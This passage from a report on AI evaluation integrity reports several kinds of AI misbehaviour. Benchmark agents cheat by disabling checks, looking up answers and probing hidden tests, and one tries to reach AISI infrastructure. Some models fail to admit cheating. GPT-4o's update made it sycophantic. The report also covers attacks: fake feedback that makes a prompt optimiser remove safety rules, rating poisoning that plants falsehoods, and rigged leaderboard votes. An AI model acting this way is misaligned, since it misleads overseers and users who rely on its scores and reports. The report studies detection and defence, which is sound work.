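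LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any developer may test private variants if there is capacity, that its rules have been public since March 2024, and that it publishes results only for publicly available models. The last rule does not prevent selection, because a company can decide which variant to release after seeing the scores.

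The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains. Singh and colleagues simulated variants with scores scattered around 1200. They report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that the researchers chose the spread of the scores arbitrarily. In its own simulation, based on real Arena data, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank towards zero as new votes arrived.

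The formula above explains most of this gap. A gain of 11 points from 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5 points (11/2.25), while a gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a spread of about 27 points (50/1.87). Sampling error can't produce a spread that wide after 3,000 votes, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters like them. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform's technical note, draws the same distinction and argues that real differences are no problem, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

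Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the live site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena points out that the confidence intervals overlap, and chance could easily explain the gap. Intervals of about ±20 points imply a standard error of about 10, so two identical models would differ by about 11 points on average. But a company can benefit even from a difference that isn't significant, by publishing the higher score. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and that gap is harder to attribute to chance.

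LMArena's argument about real differences holds only if votes reflect the quality that readers of the ranking care about. In an April 2025 statement, which the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on a blog, LMArena acknowledged that the Llama 4 model it had tested was customised for human preference and said that Meta should have made this clearer. The platform then added the version Meta had released for download. If a variant wins votes through a style that Meta's users never see, more votes will confirm its lead instead of removing it.

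The platform has since tightened its rules. Under LMArena's May 2025 policy, a score was provisional until the released model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. Arena's current policy marks the score of any model that was tested anonymously and then released as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. A version of Arena's rules dated April 2026 requires companies to confirm in writing that the model they release is identical to the one they tested. Fresh votes help correct scores that were high by luck, while the written confirmation is meant to prevent companies from substituting a different model. Neither would remove an advantage that comes from pleasing voters in ways unrelated to the quality of an answer.

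Companies can also train on data from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve greatly on one kind of test without improving much on others.

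### Letting a program rewrite the prompt

Some developers use a program called a prompt optimiser to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation. The optimiser runs the model on a batch of queries, scores the answers, asks a language model to write a better prompt, and then repeats the process with the new prompt. In a paper that first appeared in October 2025, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues tested how false signals affect this loop.

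GPT-4.1 started with a one-line prompt to be a helpful assistant. An optimiser called TextGrad, also running on GPT-4.1, revised the prompt 50 times to raise a helpfulness score from a separate reward model. Each revision used ten queries from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. After each revision, Zhao and colleagues measured the attack success rate, here the share of 300 other harmful requests that the model fulfilled. The change in the table is the highest rate in the 50 steps minus the starting rate. Because of rounding, some changes differ by 0.01 from the difference between the columns beside them.

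| Set-up | Starting rate | Highest rate | Change | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries only | 0.07 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.61 |
| Harmful queries, correctness score instead of helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.27 | +0.18 | – |
| Harmfulness score in place of the real feedback | 0.07 | 0.54 | +0.48 | – |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | +0.24 | – |
| Fake feedback inside the queries | 0.07 | 0.30 | +0.23 | 0.57 |
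| Fake feedback, only 10% of queries from HarmBench | 0.08 | 0.18 | +0.10 | 0.60 |
| Fake feedback, with every query marked off | 0.07 | 0.15 | +0.07 | 0.61 |

Harmful queries alone did no damage when the optimiser used a helpfulness score. After the first batch, it rewrote the prompt to refuse such requests, apparently because the score also rewarded safe behaviour. When the researchers scored correctness instead, the attack success rate rose by 0.18 without any false feedback. The new criterion was at fault, and an attacker only had to supply the queries.

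Replacing the feedback was far more harmful. The optimiser was still instructed to maximise helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harmfulness, so it wrote prompts that raised those scores. The worst of these prompts told the model to ignore its safety rules. A different optimiser, Trace, gave nearly the same result (+0.45). An attacker would need control of the scoring service to do this.

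The fake-feedback attack needs no such access. The attacker adds a fake score to the text of each query, high if the query is likely to draw a harmful answer and low otherwise. The optimiser reads the queries and real scores together and confuses the fake scores with the real ones. Combined with the correctness score, this attack raised the rate by 0.48, as much as full control of the feedback did.

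The attack was hard to detect from the optimised score. Helpfulness averaged 0.57 with the fake feedback and 0.61 without it, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that developers could treat such a drop as a warning. But a developer under attack would have no clean run to compare against. They would see the score rise from 0.55 at the start to an average of 0.57, even though the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled had at one point quadrupled.

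The defence enclosed every query in tags to show the optimiser where the user's text ended and the real feedback began. This cut the increase from 0.23 to 0.07 and restored the helpfulness score. An attacker who imitates the tags might bypass the defence, as the null models bypassed similar marks in AlpacaEval 2.0.

These numbers come from one run per set-up, and each uses the highest of 50 readings, which chance tends to push up. With 300 test requests and a true rate of 7%, chance alone could raise the highest reading by about three percentage points (0.03). This hardly matters for increases of 0.23 or 0.48, but it could explain a good part of the 0.07 increase that remained with the defence. The −0.02 result is more convincing because even the worst of the 50 prompts was safer than the original, despite this upward bias.

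A prompt written during an attack applies to everyone who uses the system afterwards, including people whose queries contain nothing false. The developer can at least read the prompt and restore an earlier version.

### User ratings that plant false facts

Training puts the error into a model's parameters, which nobody can read in the same way. The model that answered with stock openers had learned during training to exploit a weakness in its judge, and training with a backdoored judge could teach a model to use the trigger. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that even preference labels on neutral answers can pass a judge's traits to the model trained on them.

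Many companies also train on ratings from ordinary users, who can click thumbs up or thumbs down but can't write the model's answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can use these ratings to promote a false statement. Users can only reward what the model already produces, so the attacker asks it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs up whenever it produces the false one. Training on these ratings makes the false statement more likely, and the effect carries over to ordinary questions on the subject.

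The random choice matters because training couldn't reward the false statement if the model never produced it, and a thumbs up would teach the model very little if it already produced the statement every time. An even chance of either answer leaves plenty of room for the rating to change the model.

In the main experiment, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of which were part of an attack meant to make the model treat an invented animal as real. The model chose the false description in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker had added a realistic question to each prompt. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would not have noticed the change.

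The multiple-choice result overstates how well the model learned the falsehood. Each question had two options, so 51% is about what guessing would give. *LLM Hypnosis*, a poster from an ICLR 2026 workshop, also gives results for open questions, where the model had to produce the falsehood itself. The model stated the falsehood in 11% of open answers about the invented animal, even with a large amount of training data. For false financial news, it chose the falsehood in 86.7% of multiple-choice answers but stated it in only 8% of open answers.

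Adding honest ratings did little to dilute the effect, probably because honest users rate other subjects and so never contradict the malicious ratings. The effect depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not their share, so a company with millions of ratings can't assume that a few hundred bad ones will have little effect.

Whether the attack would work on a commercial system is unknown. The researchers simulated the ratings, and their main results come from one small model and a handful of false claims, although they checked the results on a second 7-billion-parameter model. Companies may already filter out suspicious ratings. The poster reports that GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of attempts when asked to choose at random. This shows that an attacker could obtain such answers from a much stronger model, but not that training on the ratings would teach that model the false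 claim.

### An update that users liked

Training can also go wrong when the ratings are honest. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

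OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

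Nobody attacked the system, and users presumably rated sincerely. Their ratings were still injected signals under the working definition, to the extent that they rewarded agreement when OpenAI was trying to measure usefulness. It is uncertain how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no results from training without the new signal.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users received the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal that had already shaped the model's training, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well.

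Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because its metrics were good, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good.

The airline's engineers could make the same mistake by training the refund agent on customer ratings. Because customers like hearing that their refund is on its way, the agent may learn to tell them so even when it hasn't issued one. Another group of customers would then give the new agent excellent ratings, and only the database would show that it had issued fewer refunds.

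### A model that shapes its own feedback

The model being trained usually writes the answers that people or judges compare, which gives it some influence over the results. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how this can strengthen unwanted behaviour. Preference labels don't record why an answer was preferred, so if a model's better answers also tend to promote a certain brand, preferring them rewards the promotion along with the quality.

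Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond to prompts containing a common phrase with either good answers that used the word "AI" or poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. It preferred an answer with the keyword over one without it in 41% of the resulting pairs, and the reverse in 0.1%. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1.3%.

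When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings learned to favor the word, scoring the answer that contained it higher in 77% of similar pairs. Training with this reward model raised the share of answers that used the word from 19% to 100%. Training directly on the preference pairs had the same effect.

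Simply choosing among a model's answers can amplify the behaviour without any further training. If a share b of answers contain the keyword and all of them beat all the others, the best of N answers contains it with probability

$$1-(1-b)^N$$

Hahm and colleagues tested a version of the model that mixed the two kinds of answer on all prompts. The measured rates rose almost as fast as the formula predicts.

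| Answers to choose from | Measured share with the keyword | Share if the keyword always won |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | 100.0% |

Using a better judge did not solve the problem. The researchers tried four reward models from other teams, none of which favoured the keyword, and the share of chosen answers containing it still rose. These judges correctly rewarded quality, but this model's better answers tended to contain the keyword. When the researchers weakened that link so that answers with the keyword were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 still raised the share from 11% to 33%. The share did not rise when answers with and without the keyword were about equally good.

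The biased data could also affect other models. Hahm and colleagues used it to train two small models whose good answers had no special connection with the word "AI". The share of answers containing the word rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate test, giving 5% of the preference pairs the biased pattern produced about as much amplification as the original data.

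The same process amplified nine other planted behaviours, including sexist claims, promotion of Nike and Tesla, and statements in favour of the model's survival. In every case, the researchers had deliberately trained the model to combine the behaviour with better answers. They leave open whether ordinary training creates such links. A developer or an attacker could create such a link on purpose, and the GPT-4o update suggests that agreeableness and perceived quality can occur together without anyone planning it.

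The available defences reduced the unwanted behaviour but also lowered quality. With two specialised reward models, the keyword appeared in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the trained models beat the original in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third reward model, the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons, but the keyword spread to every answer.

Collecting new preference data from the improved model and training again also helped eventually. The keyword spread as before for three rounds, and both its spread and the improvement in quality slowed sharply only in the fifth. By then the best model from each round was using the keyword in nearly all its answers, so most new pairs had it in both answers and the labels no longer favoured it.

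## How do testers detect injected signals?

An injected signal looks like any other signal in the results, so testers have to find it by comparing a score with an answer they already know, a voter with other voters, or an agent's result with the record of how the agent produced it.

### Planting items with known answers

The simplest check is to add items whose correct marks the tester already knows. Suppose the airline's testers write 50 bad replies and mix them, unlabelled, into the judge's next batch. The judge normally accepts 10% of bad replies, so it should accept about five. If it accepts 12, something has probably changed, because at its usual error rate it would accept 12 or more only about 0.3% of the time.

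A failed check doesn't show what changed, since an edited rubric, a new model version or a wrong stored correction could each cause the failure. A pass is evidence only against faults that affect every reply. The check would miss a line injected into some of a supplier's replies, because the testers' own 50 replies don't contain that line and the judge will mark them as usual.

Testers can also use pairs with known answers to check human raters. Suppose a careful rater gets 5% of obvious pairs wrong and a rater who clicks at random gets half of them wrong. If the airline plants five such pairs and drops anyone who misses two or more, it will drop about 81% of the random clickers and 2% of the careful raters. The supplier's employees on the panel would pass easily unless some of the planted pairs contained a plainly bad reply from their own product, in which case they would have to vote against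 it or risk being detected.

Testers can also run a program that returns an empty answer, or the same answer every time, and compare its score with the score it should get. The expected score is usually close to zero, but testers should work it out first. If the right response to 30 of the airline's 200 requests is to refuse a refund, an agent that does nothing leaves the database correct in those 30 cases and scores 15%. A score well above the expected one means that the scorer gives credit without any work, as WildClawBench did when it gave an empty submission full marks. A low score is weaker evidence that the scorer is sound, because a different fixed answer may still score well. On AlpacaEval 2.0, plain fixed texts won less than 1% of comparisons, but a carefully built one won 76.8%.

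Testers can detect cheating by giving a model tasks with no honest solution, since almost any pass must be false. *ImpossibleBench* uses such tasks. Testers should isolate the agent first, because in a test that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, the model tried to get into the institute's infrastructure.

### Changing one thing at a time

If testers suspect a particular cue, they can measure its effect with a paired test:

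1. Take 100 bad replies and copy each one, adding the suspected line to the copy.
2. Have the judge mark all 200 separately and in random order.
3. Count the pairs in which the judge accepts only the copy with the line (b) and those in which it accepts only the one without it (c).
4. Compare b with c.

If the line has no effect, b and c should differ only by chance. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how surprising the difference is:

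$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

In 14 of the 100 pairs (b), the judge gave the better verdict to the copy with the injected line, and in 4 (c) it gave the better verdict to the copy without it. McNemar's test leaves out the other 82 pairs because the judge gave both copies the same verdict. The test statistic, (b − c)²/(b + c), is 5.6. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so the line probably does raise the judge's marks.

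The count c matters because judges are inconsistent. In the study of misleading cues by Zhou, Huang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right (c). The test statistic is 12.8, so the difference of 93 verdicts is too large for chance, but a tester who counted only the 384 would have overstated the effect fourfold. A third copy, with a harmless sentence as long as the injected one, helps testers check whether the judge simply favors longer replies.

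When a judge compares two answers, the tester can show it the same pair in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer is shown first both times, it is choosing by position, a bias that the null models exploited.

Failing a paired test shows that a cue can sway the judge, but not that anyone has used it. To find out whether anyone has, testers have to look for the cue in the real replies, remove it and have the judge mark them again. In the earlier example, where a quarter of the bad replies carried an injected line, this would lower the airline's raw score from 49.5% to 42%. Cursor applied the same method to an agent instead of a judge when it reran the agent with a suspected leak blocked.

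All of this requires a suspicion to test. Statistical checks need less of one, since they look for anything unusual.

### Votes that honest people rarely cast

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the ranking site, compared each new vote with earlier votes on the same two models. A vote H′ is 1 if it favours the second-listed model and 0 if it favours the first. If 𝓗 is the set of earlier votes on that pair, the new vote gets the value

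$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{h \in \mathcal{H} : h \ge H'\}}{|\mathcal{H}| + 1}$$

Suppose a fifth of earlier voters chose the second model. A new vote for it then has a p of about 0.2, which is nothing remarkable. To judge a person's n votes together, Chiang and colleagues used Fisher's combination test, which adds them up as

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

and compares F with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Nine votes in a row with p = 0.2 give an F of 29.0, just over the 5% threshold of 28.9. Eight are not enough.

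Few people vote often enough for this test. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The test also detects unusual votes in only one direction. A vote for the first-listed model counts as 0, and every earlier vote is at least 0, so it always gets p = 1. A site would have to run the test in both directions to detect unusual votes for either model.

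In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues instead estimate how probable a person's whole voting record would be for an honest voter:

$$T(x) = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \Pr(x_i \mid \text{honest})$$

Here x₁ to xₙ are the person's votes, and the probabilities come from past voting. The site simulates many honest voters, calculates T for each, and flags the real person if fewer than 1% of the simulated voters score as high. This rule would flag about 900 of 90,000 honest users.

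Some of the 900 would have been unlucky, but others would have unusual tastes or knowledge. A retired fares specialist on the airline's panel might keep voting against a fluent reply because it quotes the wrong rule. That voting record looks much like sabotage in the test, and dropping such people removes some of the panel's best evidence.

A careful attacker, meanwhile, can follow the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. The platform could respond by publishing slightly altered ratings, which gives it two predictions to compare:

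$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{\Pr(x \mid \text{follows the altered ratings})}{\Pr(x \mid \text{honest})}$$

A high ratio suggests that a voter is copying the published list. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows that no other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more of these voters, provided both sets of probabilities are right. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could still avoid detection by hiring many people, so they measure a defence by how many malicious votes one person can cast before being detected.

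An attacker may need only a few votes to change a ranking. In the Chatbot Arena data that Oyarhoseini and colleagues studied, nine well-chosen extra votes among 57,477 were enough to change the top model. This held even when each added vote went to the higher-ranked model in the pair, as an honest voter's usually would. If nine accounts each cast one of these votes, no test of individual voters would find anything odd. In practice, the site chooses the pairs, so an attacker would have to wait for the right ones to appear.

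### Sudden shifts and conflicting measures

Testers can also flag sudden increases in votes that favour particular models, as *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) suggests. But honest votes also arrive in bursts. Chiang and colleagues saw voting spike whenever the site added models or updated its ranking. Developers have most to gain from rigged votes when a model launches, which is also when honest spikes would make this check least useful.

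Slow changes can also occur without tampering. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards among human raters, using votes collected over many months on fixed versions of models. If raters become harder to please, an unchanged model will lose approval. The airline could allow for this by including one old version of its agent in every round. If the old version's approval falls along with the new version's, the raters or the requests have probably changed.

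Testers can often learn more from a disagreement between two measures than from a shift in one. Poolside became suspicious when its model's score jumped on SWE-Bench Pro and nowhere else. *Exploiting Leaderboards* proposes a trusted ranking that counts only votes from verified users and retires its prompts quickly. Any divergence between this ranking and a second one would be a warning sign.

Two measures will usually differ somewhat even without injection, so the tester needs to know the normal gap. If the airline's judge has always scored 3 to 5 points above the database check and now scores 11 above it, someone should read the replies. Even then, injection may not be the cause. In Li's customer-service data, the judge and the database check disagreed about Claude 3.5 Sonnet largely because the judge applied a written rule that the database check did not cover.

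The measures also need separate sources of feedback. OpenAI's A/B test and training signal gave similar results for the sycophantic GPT-4o, but both relied on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### Reading what the agent did

Testers can often tell from the transcript, but not from the score, whether an agent solved a task or looked up the answer. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool, described in December 2025, that uses language models to review them.

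The first reviewers were deliberately over-sensitive. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, one approach was to flag every internet search, and another was to flag every successful solution that differed from the expected one. People then read the flagged runs and narrowed the rubric. This order makes sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will probably never see a case that nobody flagged.

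CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the finished system. Three reviewer models receive the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. Each reviewer identifies any cheating, cites the relevant messages and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The tool averages the three confidence ratings and reports cases with a mean of at least 5.

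Reviewers struggled to tell whether the agent had succeeded when they didn't have the original score. They also flagged legitimate work as cheating when they didn't have the intended solution, especially in security challenges, where designers hide the secret string in many different places. Providing the solution reduced these false alarms, and clearer task rules reduced them further.

Averaging steadies the verdicts but can hide a detection by a single reviewer. If one of three reviewers reports a confidence of 10 and the other two find nothing and count as zero, the average is only 3.3, and the run goes unreported. Cases on which the reviewers disagree are therefore worth checking, and CAISI used them to find unclear rules in its rubric.

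People then confirmed every successful case before CAISI reported it. Hamin and Edelman report that cheating succeeded in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, another security test. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by disabling checks in 0.2%. Attempts were much more common. Every model in CAISI's Cybench data tried to guess a secret string at least once, and none ever guessed right. The number of attempts is therefore a poor estimate of how wrong a score is.

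CAISI later contributed its methods to a joint guide with AISI, METR and others, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). The guide recommends reading some transcripts by hand before building any tool. Good candidates are successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and runs by a model that solves hard tasks while failing easier ones. The guide also recommends using keyword searches, fixed rules and reviewer models together, because each misses different things. In one example, a search for apologetic phrases found only some of the runs in which an agent had refused to work, because models refuse in too many ways for a word list to cover.

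Transcripts can also expose faults in a scorer. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes scorers that accept the right words even when "not" comes before them, and agents that list every possible answer so that one is bound to match.

Some patterns are visible only across many runs. Suppose the refund agent states the correct amount before opening the booking. This looks like a lucky guess if it happens in one transcript, but forty such transcripts suggest that the agent had the answers. Meerkat, a tool by Stein and colleagues, is designed to find such patterns by clustering the runs before searching them, whereas an ordinary reviewer reads each run separately. Grouping similar runs should make a repeated oddity easier to notice and let the search focus on suspicious groups. It should help less with a shortcut that an agent used only once.

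### Why most flags may be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when injected signals are rare. Suppose 40 of the airline's 2,000 transcripts contain an injected signal. Its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It will flag 36 contaminated transcripts and 98 clean ones (5% of 1,960), so only 36 of the 134 flags, or about 27%, are correct.

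In general, if π is the share of runs that are contaminated, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of clean runs that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies the same detector to 2,000 runs, using cheating rates from real evaluations. CAISI's rates are for successful cheating, while AISI's rate, which The Decoder reported, is for attempts.

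| Source of the rate | Contaminated runs | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | 0.3% | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Airline example | 2% | 36 | 98 | 27% |
| CAISI, CVE-Bench | 4.8% | 86 | 95 | 48% |
| AISI, attempts by GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 254 | 86 | 75% |

Acting on flags without checking them could do more harm than the cheating. The 40 contaminated runs can raise the airline's score by at most 2 points. If the airline failed every flagged run, and the 98 clean runs among them had all passed honestly, it would take 4.9 deserved points off the score.

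Having people confirm the flags solves this problem with a reasonable amount of work, since they read 134 transcripts instead of 2,000. A second reviewer model might reduce that work. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, both models would flag about 32 runs correctly and 5 wrongly, so 87% of the flags they agreed on would be right. But both models may well wrongly flag the same odd-looking but innocent transcripts, and requiring two flags would raise the number of missed runs from 4 to about 8.

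Human labels matter even more when testers compare the cheating rates of two models. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) repeated many analyses using labels written by language models, and reached wrong statistical conclusions in 31–50% of cases. As few as 100 human labels controlled false positives better than elaborate model-based corrections. That result concerns text labelling in general. Cheating on Cybench is so rare that 100 randomly chosen transcripts would probably contain no cases, so testers should draw some of the transcripts from the flagged runs.

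### What a clean review can miss

Reviewer models make mistakes that a tester may not notice. Dubois and colleagues report that some describe things that aren't in the transcript, lose track of long transcripts, or favour models similar to themselves. In their own project, reviewers sometimes continued the agent's task instead of assessing it, an accidental form of prompt injection in which the reviewer treated text in the transcript as instructions. The guide recommends marking clearly where the transcript begins and ends, but an agent could still output text designed to mislead its reviewer, as the null models did with AlpacaEval's judge.

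Good validation results may not carry over to a harder question. In the same project, a reviewer classified refusals correctly in 99% of 400 samples. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and according to the guide, reviewer models detect explicit signs of reward hacking better than subtle ones.

AISI estimated how much cheating its reviewer missed by testing it on cases people had already found. This is sensible, but it can't measure how well the reviewer spots a kind of cheating that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose the airline's detector catches 90% of runs that use familiar shortcuts but only 30% of those that use a new one, and all 40 contaminated runs use the new one. It would miss 28 of them, which could distort the score by up to 1.4 points. Similarly, Anthropic's first check missed leaked BrowseComp solutions that an improved check later found.

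Testers can't rely on an agent's own account to reveal cheating. AISI found that models often failed to admit to it. It also saw cases in which a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. AISI warns that its current methods may become less effective as models become more capable.

To find out what the detector misses, people have to read some of the runs it passed. In the airline's case, the detector passed 1,866 runs, four of which were contaminated. If the testers read 100 of these at random, they have about an 80% chance of finding no contaminated runs. That result would still be compatible with as many as 54 contaminated runs among the 1,866. The testers have already confirmed 36 others, so the total could be anywhere from 36 to 90.

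A transcript also records only what the agent read, wrote and did, so testers can't use it to detect a rigged vote or an edited rubric. They can't tell from it whether the model worked out an answer or memorised it in training.

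## How can an evaluation be made harder to distort?

Transcript reviews and statistical checks miss some injected signals, so testers also try to keep these signals from affecting the score. After CAISI found that agents had cheated in its own tests, for example, it changed how it sets up and words several benchmarks. It published the changes and their drawbacks in December 2025.

### Put the scorer out of reach

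The first step is to score the system somewhere it can't change. When the refund agent finishes a request, the airline could shut the agent down, copy the booking database to a second machine and run the script there. The agent then couldn't edit the script or its output. But the copy would include any false entries the agent had already made, so the airline should also limit the agent to the ordinary booking functions, with no direct access to the records.

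An evaluation can still be distorted if the agent is only partly separated from the scoring. The SWE-bench Verified harness usually restores the original test files before scoring, which undoes any edits the agent made to them. But the agent's code still runs alongside the restored tests, and BenchJack reached a near-perfect score on the benchmark.

Closing loopholes can noticeably lower scores. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, ddkang describes how two fixes to the security benchmark blocked shortcuts and reduced agents' success rates. CAISI was working to adopt the new version.

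Separation takes extra machines and time, and it may cause honest work to fail. If an agent installs a library that its program needs, the program will fail on a clean machine without it. The task instructions therefore have to explain what will carry over to the clean machine.

### Hide some tests and remove the answers

Held-out tests can catch solutions that fit only the visible tests. CAISI suggests hidden software tests that check different values from the visible ones, so a program with the expected outputs written into it will fail.

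The airline could similarly keep 50 of its 200 requests private. Suppose the new version resolves 81% of the public requests and 70% of the private ones. Chance could explain this 11-point difference, because with only 50 private requests the margin of error is about 14 points, so a private set this small can reveal only a large distortion.

Hidden tests can also leak during a run. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. Testers can prevent this by running the hidden tests only once, after the final submission.

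Hidden tests can also be unfair. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because some tests rejected correct solutions over an unstated detail, such as the name of a helper function, and others checked for behaviour the task description never mentioned.

Testers should remove any answers from the task environment. CAISI lists configuration files, project histories and other files that reveal solutions. Removing them takes little effort, but testers still need the solutions to review transcripts. CAISI suggests that benchmark developers share solutions only on request, to keep them out of training data and away from agents.

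### Limit the network

Before deciding what to block, CAISI looked at what agents had used the internet for. The most common use was installing software packages. On cybersecurity tasks, agents also read documentation and used FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers that helps with some cryptography challenges. CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline. For cyber tests, it allows package installation and access to a short list of approved sites.

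The allowlist is a compromise, because an answer could still turn up on any permitted site. Package installation carries a similar risk, since o3 once read a fix in a newer version of a library. CAISI plans to keep monitoring what agents try to reach and to adjust the policy.

During the investigation, CAISI also learned from transcripts posted by other evaluators that they ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. CAISI had found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation. It now asks benchmark developers to state which tools and access an agent should have.

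Restrictions can make a system look less capable than it is, because they remove legitimate help along with leaked answers, as Cursor's restrictions did. The airline could separate the two effects with a third run, offline but with a saved copy of the fare rules. Suppose its agent scores 81% with open web access, 72% offline, and 77% in the third run. If we ignore sampling error, the fare rules account for five of the nine lost points, so leaked answers could have added at most four. An underestimate does the most harm in tests for dangerous abilities, where it could make a model seem safer than it is.

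### Mark untrusted text and limit each source's influence

Some outside text has to reach the judge or the agent, but testers can label it. Labels weakened the fake-feedback attack on a prompt optimiser, but the null models' outputs got past similar labels by imitating them.

Removing text that the judge doesn't need is safer than labelling it. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a filter for grant applications that keeps only visible text, stripping out hidden layers, comments and invisible characters. It also logs anything suspicious for an auditor to check later. Like other filters, it would miss a persuasive abstract, and it would presumably drop charts too. Bicakci describes a design but reports no test results.

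The last step is to combine marks so that no single source can decide the result. Suppose the airline divides its raters into five groups by employer, and the shares preferring the new version are 47%, 48%, 49%, 50% and 95%. The new version wins if the airline uses the average, 57.8%, but loses if it uses the median, 49%. With five groups, the median stays within the range of the honest groups if at most two are corrupt.

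This fails if the supplier's employees are spread across all the groups. It can also discard good evidence, because the group at 95% might be fares specialists who noticed something the others missed. The airline should look into an outlying group before ignoring it.

### Rewriting the rules

CAISI also found that its instructions to agents had been inconsistent. Its Cybench prompt did not tell agents not to look up flags or walkthroughs. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack software with known flaws, the old rule was too broad because it restricted agents to the materials provided. Human researchers often download a program's source code to study it.

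The new rule lets agents download and inspect the source code, but forbids them to look up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. A second rule requires them to use the flaw described in the task. An agent that crashes the server with a generic denial-of-service attack now fails, even if a crash was the specified outcome.

According to CAISI, testers also have to enforce their rules, because a model could otherwise score higher by ignoring them. People can find and discard the affected runs if violations are rare, but if they are common, a second model judge can check every run and fail those that break a rule.

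### Can instructions stop cheating?

In July 2026, the security company Dreadnode published a large test of how well instructions work without such enforcement. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models from seven providers the 23 medium-difficulty challenges in Cybench. Each model attempted each challenge once under each of three conditions, for up to 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

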